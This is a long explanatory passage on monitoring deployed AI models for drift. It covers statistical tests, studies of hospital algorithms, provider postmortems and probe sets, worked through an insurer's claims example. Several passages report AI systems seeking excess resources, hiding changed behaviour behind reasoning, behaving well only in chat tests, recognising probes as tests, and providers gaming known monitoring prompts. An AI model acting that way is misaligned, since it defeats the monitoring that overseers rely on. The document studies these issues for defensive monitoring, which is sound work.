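Neither method works directly on a customer's letter. For text, analysts can use a language model to turn each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A kernel two-sample test then compares the two sets of embeddings. The kernel κ measures how alike two claims are, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0:

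κ(*x*, *x*′) = exp( −‖*x* − *x*′‖² / σ )

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and σ is usually the median distance between claims. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 among January's claims, 0.64 among June's, and 0.60 between the two months. The result is 0.62 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.60 = 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this, the software shuffles the month labels many times and recalculates the figure each time.

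The test can detect a shift even when each claim looks plausible on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this approach to language-model traffic to detect people who send many ordinary-looking queries in order to copy a model. It calibrates the alarm on windows of normal traffic. An insurer could similarly look for repair shops that have started splitting their bills. But the kernel test is slow, because comparing 10,000 old claims with 10,000 new ones involves about 200 million pairs. Its result also doesn't show what has changed.

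A trained classifier is more informative. The analysts label every claim "old" or "new", train the classifier on half of them to tell the two apart, and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out claims, accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. The analysts can then read the claims the classifier scored as most likely to be new.

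This method fails when something trivial separates the periods. If the form's footer includes the month, the classifier will tell the periods apart almost perfectly even if the claims are otherwise the same. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) gives a similar warning about any feature that simply increases with time.

### How the input detectors compare

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared detection methods in *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study that used two sets of small images. They altered the sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

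| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method looked for changes in the outputs of an existing model built for another purpose. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of the small ones. An insurer could apply this method by tracking how often its claims model refuses claims, provided the model itself has not changed.

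Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one dataset, the old images showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other, but this did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests also found a shift between the official training and test halves of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes were drawn slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest labelling the new cases that look least like the old ones and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this took between a hundredth and a thousandth as many labels as labelling everything. The method requires someone who can label cases promptly.

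Singh's more recent comparison also tested sensitivity by gradually raising the ages of the people in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days, the classifier on up to 46%, and the kernel test almost never. A change in one numerical column is the ideal case for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so this ranking may not apply to letters. The false-alarm counts are also puzzling, because a single test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports fewer than one for both the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and kernel tests at every batch size. The stability index results are easier to trust because they fit the index's known behaviour with small samples.

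In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied language-model traffic using the English conversations in WildChat. They trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. In each of 192 combinations, GPT-4o judged the model's responses against those of a model trained on prompts that matched the test. Seegmiller and Preum measured shift with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 when two sets of text are similar.

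| Type of shift | MAUVE score | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of prompts scored 0.96, so all three shifts were real. The measured shift and the losses grew together over time, which is encouraging for using such a score as a warning. Across the three types of shift, however, the score was a poor guide to harm. New user groups caused a smaller measured shift than later months did, but twice as many losses.

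Part of that contrast may come from the study's design. In the tests over time, the competing model's training data covered the earlier months as well as the later ones, so the two models had more in common than in the other tests. The losses also reflect how much a small model gains from training on matching prompts, and a large general model might have smaller losses. Seegmiller and Preum did not test alarms, so insurers cannot get a false-alarm rate from the study.

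### Correcting for a change in the share of bad claims

If only the proportion of bad claims has changed, the insurer can estimate the new proportion from the model's decisions alone. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and give a medical example. A model learns to recognise pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. In January it suddenly finds pneumonia in 5%. More patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did before.

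Rogan and Gladen's correction for an imperfect grader works here too, with the model's refusals in place of the grader's flags. If the model refuses a share *R* of all claims, *s* of the bad ones and *a* of the good ones, the share of claims that are bad is

*b* = (*R* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose January's labels show that the model refuses 80% of bad claims and 5% of good ones. With 10% of claims bad, it refuses 12.5% overall. In June it refuses 20% overall, so the estimated share of bad claims is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 20%. The insurer can then work out, without any labels from June, that the model's error rate must have risen from 6.5% to 8.0%.

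With more than two possible decisions, the same calculation uses a table of how often the model gives each answer for each correct answer. The table must be invertible, which in the example means that the model must refuse bad claims and good ones at different rates. The closer those rates are, the noisier the estimate. Every correct answer must also have occurred in the old data. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the model, weighting each training case by the ratio of its correct answer's new share to its old share. In the example, each bad claim would count twice and each good one 0.89 times.

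The method depends on P(*x*|*y*) staying the same, so both bad and good claims must look as they did before. That is reasonable for a disease that keeps producing the same symptoms, but less so for fraudsters who change their methods. Suppose the share of bad claims doubles from 10% to 20%, but the new ones come with convincing forged receipts, so the model refuses only 40% of all bad claims. Its refusal rate is then 12%, and the formula gives a bad share of 9.3%, so the insurer would conclude that fraud had fallen slightly when it had doubled. A court ruling that moves drain claims from the bad group to the good one also breaks the assumption.

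### Following errors as the labels arrive

Detecting concept drift requires labels, which sequential detectors use one at a time. They read a one for each wrong decision and a zero for each correct one. When they detect a change, they raise an alarm and sometimes estimate when the change began.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

*S* = max( 0, previous *S* + *error* − *k* )

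Suppose the usual error rate is 3% and the insurer wants to know if it doubles. Setting *k* halfway between, at 4.5%, means each wrong decision adds 0.955 to the score and each correct one subtracts 0.045. At the usual rate, the score keeps falling back to zero. At 6%, it climbs by an average of 0.015 per claim. With an alarm at a score of 5, the insurer would detect the change after roughly 260 labelled claims and get a false alarm about once every 5,000 claims. If the assessor grades 500 claims a month, the delay is about two weeks and a false alarm occurs about every ten months.

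CUSUM detects changes quickly because the insurer specifies the usual rate in advance. If the usual rate were actually 4.5%, the score would not tend to fall, and false alarms would occur every several hundred claims.

The drift detection method, or DDM, learns the normal rate from the data. After *i* claims it calculates the error rate so far, *p*, and its standard error, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*). It remembers the values from the point at which *p* + *s* was lowest, and raises an alarm when

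*p* + *s* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

The lowest error rate DDM records may be due to luck. DDM usually starts checking after 30 cases, and at a 3% error rate there is a 40% chance that the model gets all of the first 30 right. The recorded minimums for the error rate and its standard deviation are then both zero, so the next error triggers an alarm. After a long stable period, DDM reacts too slowly because thousands of old results dilute the new ones.

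ADWIN, for adaptive windowing, forgets old results when they no longer fit. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If their error rates differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In the basic version the threshold is

ε = √( ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*m*) ), with 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, *n* is their total, and δ limits false alarms. ADWIN doesn't require a known normal rate, but it does require strong evidence before it signals a change. With 1,000 results in each part and the common setting of δ = 0.002, the error rates must differ by about 12 percentage points. Tighter versions of the formula still require a difference of several points, so ADWIN could take a long time to detect a rise from 3% to 6%.

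Oda compared detectors on four kinds of simulated stream, with ten runs of each kind and 20,000 cases per stream. The rule for the correct answer changed halfway through in two kinds, only the inputs changed in the third, and nothing changed in the fourth.

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Missed changes | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% in one kind of stream | 56–5,320 |
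| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley (a variant of CUSUM) | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Classifier on inputs only | 0% | All changes of rule | 1,000 |
| Oda's own monitor | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

Adjusting the settings did not fix the older detectors. Page–Hinkley stopped giving false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one kind of stream, and DDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. The model in these tests kept learning from each label, so its errors may have subsided soon after a change. A fixed claims model would keep making those errors, which might make the change easier to detect.

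The detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. An insurer would want such an alarm, because 400 wrong decisions are just as bad when a wet winter caused them. But the remedy depends on what changed. New instructions would fix the model's handling of blocked drains, while extra water damage claims may need to go to clerks.

Oda's monitor is designed to separate the two causes. It trains two classifiers to guess whether a case is old or recent. One gets only the input, and the other gets the correct answer as well. If *Z* is the period a case came from, the information that a labelled case carries about it splits into two parts:

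I(*Z*; *X*, *Y*) = I(*Z*; *X*) + I(*Z*; *Y*|*X*)

The first part measures input drift. The second is zero unless the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, so if knowing the answer improves the guess, there is concept drift. The monitor has a third result for periods with few comparable cases. If the insurer starts covering pets, there are no old pet claims to compare with the new ones, so nobody can tell from the data whether a rule has changed.

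In one experiment, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels on a stream where only the inputs had changed, and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Oda presents the monitor as the only detector that made no mistakes, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could also make none in 40 runs. Most of the evidence comes from simulated data and from the monitor's inventor.

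### Setting an alarm that people will answer

With 10,000 claims a month, even small differences are usually statistically significant. Suppose one percentage point of the desk's claims moves from windscreens to water damage. This shift is significant at the 5% level when tested against known long-run shares, although it adds only nine wrong decisions a month. The p-value measures how easily chance could explain a change, but the insurer still has to decide how many extra errors justify an investigation. The tests also assume that claims are independent, but one hailstorm can produce 300 nearly identical claims, which makes the p-values too small.

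Monitoring many features is another source of false alarms. If the desk tests 40 independent features every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.125% per feature. This limits false alarms to about one day in 20, or 18 days a year, but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. Some newer sequential tests stay valid however often an analyst checks the results. In Oda's experiments, one such test took about 20% longer to detect a change.

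Late labels delay the detection of concept drift by at least as long as they take to arrive. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 cases, detection came 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300, and when the delay was 2,000 cases, it came after 3,300. The delays did not affect the detection of input drift. An insurer that waits three months for fraud findings will therefore detect concept drift at least three months late. The assessor's grades arrive sooner, but they help only if she knows about the new ruling. A clerk who reads the legal bulletins will learn of changes in law or policy wording before they show up in any of these statistics.

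The choice of baseline can determine whether a change triggers an alarm. Suppose the share of water damage claims rises by one point a month, from 20% to 30%, while windscreen claims fall to match. Comparing each month with the previous one gives a stability index below 0.001, while comparing the last month with the first gives 0.063. A fixed baseline catches slow changes, but it keeps raising alarms about a change that everyone has accepted, and a January baseline makes normal summer patterns look like drift. Using the same month of the previous year accounts for seasonal variation if that year was normal. Running two baselines, one recent and one a year old, takes little extra work.

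Medicine has no settled thresholds that other fields could adopt. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommend monitoring after deployment, but that the methods and thresholds for action remain poorly standardised.

### Drift in working clinical systems

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The share of patients for whom the model raised alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

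The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient went into hospital, because nurses had complained of too many alerts. Across the 24 hospitals, the alert rate had already reached 15% after two weeks, so a simple chart of the model's outputs might have prompted the same decision a little earlier. The chart would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy.

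Managers can miss a slower decline if they track only overall accuracy. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days. They compared its scores from the end of 2016 with those from the end of 2020, using data on about 5.5 million veterans each time. Accuracy was 89.9% in both years, but precision among the veterans it ranked in the top tenth for risk fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were about 18,000 more false positives.

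Nineteen of the algorithm's inputs had shifted, mostly during the pandemic, so an input detector would probably have raised an alarm. The alarm would not have led to a fix, because retraining the algorithm without the shifted inputs did not reduce the decline. The published rates suggest a simpler explanation, which is that deaths and admissions fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0% while the algorithm still placed a tenth of all veterans in its top tenth. That alone would have lowered precision to about 14.5%. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in 2023, almost two years after the last of these outcomes.

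Missing data may give earlier warning of unreliable predictions than changes in the patients. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. The predicted risks became less reliable as more inputs were missing or late, but this decline had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. Staff could see missing inputs immediately, while confirmed diagnoses for one system took two to eight weeks.

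These are associations, and two problems that both worsen over time can appear linked even when neither causes the other. Kopanitsa allowed for a general time trend in the main analysis, but four anonymous systems at one organisation are a small sample. Still, counting the claims that reach the model without a receipt or a readable photograph requires no labels and almost no statistics, and a sudden rise would give the insurer a specific problem to fix.

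## Detecting changes in the model's own behaviour

Suppose the claims desk now lets the candidate model decide windscreen claims. In May its refusal rate rises, although tests detect no input drift and the rules are the same as in April. The rise could be chance or a change in the model's behaviour. To find out, the insurer can send the model the same closed claims at regular intervals and compare its answers.

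### How answers change under the same name

The insurer uses the model through an API, which sends requests to the supplier's computers and returns answers. Each request names a model, but requests that name the same model may reach different systems.

The supplier may update the model itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

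A change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, can have a similar effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

The software and hardware used to run a model can also affect its output. A provider may switch to a less precise copy of the model that is cheaper to run, or move requests to different chips. Even without such a change, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations. This can change which word the model produces next when two are almost equally likely.

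Finally, the insurer itself can cause the change. If someone uploads a new edition of the policy wording, a model that looks up the wording may answer differently. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) lists stale documents, the wrong stored memory and routing to a weaker model among the reasons a deployed system can give a fluent but wrong answer.

The insurer can narrow down the cause of a change in answers by sending its test claims both through the whole claims system and straight to the supplier's API with fixed instructions and documents. If only the claims system's answers change, the cause is probably in the insurer's own software or documents.

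### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that part of the decline reflected the format of the answers. The June version put formatting marks for chat software around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct. In another test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime, and every number used was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" therefore seemed to have lost an ability to identify primes that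 it may never have had.

If an insurer's claims software expects the single word "approve" and the model starts adding an explanation, payments may fail even though the decisions are still right. The insurer should therefore record format and decision separately. Its test cases should also include claims that deserve refusal. Otherwise, a model that refuses more claims of every kind will only look worse, even if it now catches more fraud.

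The study of GPT-4's decline compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says the decline happened without any version change. The study is good evidence that updates can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that a provider silently altered a fixed version. It also measured how often a version's answer changed when the same question was repeated (2.8% and 7.0%), which is the kind of baseline any later comparison needs.

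### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs that the insurer sends to the model repeatedly, much like the anchor set for checking graders. The procedure is:

1. Choose closed claims of every type, including some that are hard to decide, and freeze their files.
2. Run the whole set several times with the same settings, starting a new session for each claim.
3. Reduce each answer to its decision, so that two wordings of "approve" count as the same.
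4. Repeat the runs on a schedule.
5. Investigate when the answers differ by more than they did between the first runs.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, use the same kind of repeated sampling. They warn that deciding which answers are equivalent is itself a source of error and needs checking.

The third step is necessary because wording varies so much. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.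 GPT-4o-mini therefore gave roughly five to seven different wordings per prompt. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

Nicholson measured only differences in wording, so these figures probably overstate how often a claims decision would change. The study is also small, and its description of the Llama model is inconsistent. Still, it shows that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

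### Separating noise from change

The simplest measure is the rate of changed outcomes:

changed-outcome rate = probes with a different decision / all probes

If the model approves a claim with probability *p* on each run, two runs will disagree on that claim with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 2% when *p* is 0.99 and 50% when *p* is 0.5, so most disagreements between runs come from borderline claims.

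Suppose the insurer has 200 probes. The model always makes the same decision on 188 of them and approves each of the other 12 half the time. Two runs of the unchanged model will disagree on six claims on average, or 3%. In 96% of comparisons, the number will be between three and nine. If today's run differs from the baseline run on 14 claims, the model has changed, because the 12 borderline claims can produce at most 12 disagreements.

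This measure can miss a real change. Suppose an update makes the model refuse all 12 borderline claims. The baseline run approved about six of them, so about six outcomes will differ, exactly as before the update. To detect the change, the insurer has to run each claim several times and compare the shares of each decision. The total variation distance does this:

distance = ½ Σ | *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ |

Here *p*ₖ is the share of baseline runs that gave decision *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of recent runs. The distance is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the two periods have no decision in common. A borderline claim that goes from half approvals to none has a distance of ½ × (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. The table shows what the insurer would find on average if it ran every claim 20 times in each period:

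| What happened | Changed outcomes between two single runs | Average distance over 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.008 |
| The model now refuses eight claims it always approved | 14 | 0.048 |
| The model now refuses all 12 borderline claims | 6 | 0.030 |

The distance is slightly above zero even when the model hasn't changed, because two samples of 20 rarely match exactly. But chance would seldom raise it above 0.011, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the distances after the two updates. Each check takes 4,000 model decisions, which the insurer could reduce by repeating only the borderline claims and running the rest once. The distance doesn't show whether the new decisions are better, so someone has to read the claims whose decisions changed or compare those decisions with known outcomes.

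Some companies already run probes on a schedule. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a system at their employer, Yellow.ai, that retested 35 customer service agents every day for three weeks. Simple agents had an average of 23 tests and complex ones 112. The tests used prepared results instead of live tools. About 99% of the 735 daily runs had no failures, and roughly seven had at least one. The system treats any newly failed test as drift and proposes a change to the agent's instructions. Because it has no measure of ordinary variation, some of those changes may be responses to chance failures.

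### Detecting changes through an API

A provider's change usually affects the whole model, so a monitor can often detect it with prompts unrelated to insurance. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), checks whether two APIs, or one API at two different times, have the same distribution of answers. It uses a kernel test like the one for comparing claim texts, but compares two answers by counting the positions at which their tokens differ.

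Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper test. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and these carry more information than the one token the model picks. The monitor sends the letter "x" repeatedly, asks for one token in reply and averages each token's log probability. It then calculates

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ | *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ |

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two periods and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose one token's average falls from −0.7 to −1.0, which means its probability drops from about 50% to 37%, and another's rises from −1.6 to −1.2. *S* is then (0.3 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.35. As in the kernel test, the software shuffles the period labels to find out how often chance would produce a value this large.

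To compare the methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models, for instance by training them a little more or deleting some of their weights. The AUC measures how well each method ranks changed models above unchanged ones.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

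The uncertainty intervals for the last two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities is the price.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) every hour for over four months. They flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. Two said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. At least one of the changes was probably superficial, a difference in how the provider split text into tokens.

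Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for inputs where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens disappears from the answers. The 12 borderline claims are sensitive to model changes for the same reason.

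The monitor sends five such inputs three times each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in 25% of cases, but it does so on all five inputs only about 0.1% of the time. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI recorded the cause of one in its public change log: it was now sending requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two others may have had a similar cause, and the remaining five are unexplained.

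An alarm from either method doesn't show what changed or whether the change affects claims. An insurer could use one of the methods as a cheap hourly check and run its claim probes whenever the alarm goes off.

### A change that reasoning hid

In an October 2026 study, Kaplan examined changes in a model's "disposition", his term for its stable tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests. He trained two open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether they would seek more resources or access than their task needed. Another model classified the replies.

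He first measured the noise by having each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly for two configurations, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better grader. The test could reliably detect a shift of about three percentage points in the steadiest configuration and 6.5 to 11 points in the others. Readings of one unchanged model also varied by up to three points between servers, so an insurer that collects all its baseline runs in one afternoon may underestimate the noise.

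One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how far its rate of acceptable answers fell compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

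With reasoning on, the drops at 75% and below were too small to distinguish from noise. In a separate experiment with the 75% model, letting it reason for just 256 tokens reduced the drop from 21 points to five. Replacing that reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but less.

The cause is unclear. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour the model learned in its original safety training. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning towards a bad answer and then concealing it.

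The study tested two small models that the researcher had changed on purpose, and it used only one training run for most of the harmful shares. Larger models may behave differently, and nobody has shown that an ordinary provider update has this effect. But reasoning takes time and money, so an insurer might well reduce it during a busy month. The insurer should therefore run its probes at every reasoning setting it might use.

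### Testing a new version before switching

Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model until they choose to move to a newer one. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers write down what they need from the model, test each kind of risk separately and block an update that misses a threshold. For example, a customer might require 95% of its database code to pass and every structured record to have a valid format.

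A trial reported in April 2026 tested seven Claude models on 25 prompts in three areas, with three to five runs of each. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable across versions, but tasks that required a strict data format went wrong more often. Some newer models returned empty records or wrapped their output in extra material. An insurer that looked only at an average score could miss such a fault, even though it might stop every payment.

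The trial was too small to measure how common such regressions are. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced change in infrastructure, but chance is at least as plausible, because a model that fails a test one time in five will still pass it three times in a row about half the time.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

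Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is an unusually detailed provider's account of changes in a model's behaviour. Three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers caused far more requests to be misdirected. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

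The second came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or code contained obvious errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third dated back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025, engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The fault affected a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. With some models and batch sizes, this method could pick entirely the wrong tokens, so a prompt that worked on one request might fail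 on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

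User reports, which began in early August, led to the discovery. By the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. The company corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

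The insurer's 200 probes would probably have missed the first fault for most of August. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only one or two probes would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to notice when six outcomes change even without a fault. At 16%, about 32 probes would have gone to the wrong servers. If a quarter of those had led to a different decision, the number of changed outcomes would have risen from six to about 14.

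### Later reports from providers

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the problem to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
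- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write at most 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of evaluations later included one on which scores fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems users had complained about. The bug in the second change had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations and to have more of its staff use the public version.

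These faults affected only the products built on the API, so probes sent directly to the API would have missed all of them. Probes of Claude Code would also have missed the second fault unless they left a session idle for an hour and then continued it.

A wave of complaints does not always have one clear cause. When OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports of declining quality in October 2025, it found a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and smaller problems, but no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). In both of Anthropic's cases, though, complaints from users were the first warning. An insurer could make complaints more useful by giving its clerks a button that records the claim number, the time and the model version.

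### What a probe set can miss

A probe set covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In Kaplan's preliminary run, one of seven kinds of behaviour worsened by about 18 percentage points, but the average across all seven did not change significantly. He also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks with tools. If the insurer's agent can issue payments, probes that test only its decisions may therefore miss a change in how it acts.

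Probes also become outdated as repair prices rise and new products appear. A set from two years ago no longer resembles the desk's work, even if the model answers it exactly as before. If the insurer replaces all the probes at once, it cannot compare the new results with earlier ones. It could instead replace a tenth of them each quarter, run the old and new claims side by side for a month, and compare only the claims that both periods share. The supplier should also agree not to train on the probes, because a later model might otherwise do well on them and badly on similar claims.

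A model may also recognise a probe as a test. Two AI graders rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like tests, giving them an average of six out of seven. The most test-like questions showed no less change than the others, which is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not include a model that was deliberately hiding its behaviour. The provider could also recognise probes and, as Chauvin and colleagues note, give consistent answers to known monitoring prompts while changing everything else. A lone letter "x" sent every hour is easy to spot, but closed claims with fresh dates and reference numbers, sent at irregular times among the day's real ones, would be much harder to pick out. The insurer's software would need to block any payment on them.

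## Tracking the model's confidence

The claims desk can also log a confidence for each decision, an estimate, from 0% to 100%, of how likely the decision is to be right. The insurer could let the model decide the claims it is confident about and send the rest to clerks. The insurer could also use the average confidence to estimate the month's accuracy before any labels arrive.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

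There are five common sources:

- Class probabilities: a classifier, which chooses among fixed options, gives each one a probability, such as 93% for "approve" and 7% for "refuse".
- Token probabilities: analysts read off the probability that a language model gave to the token "approve", or average over a longer answer.
- A stated percentage: the instructions ask the model to write down how sure it is.
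- Agreement: the insurer runs the same claim ten times, and if nine runs approve it, the confidence is 90%.
- An error predictor: analysts use labelled past decisions to train a separate model to predict when the main one is wrong.

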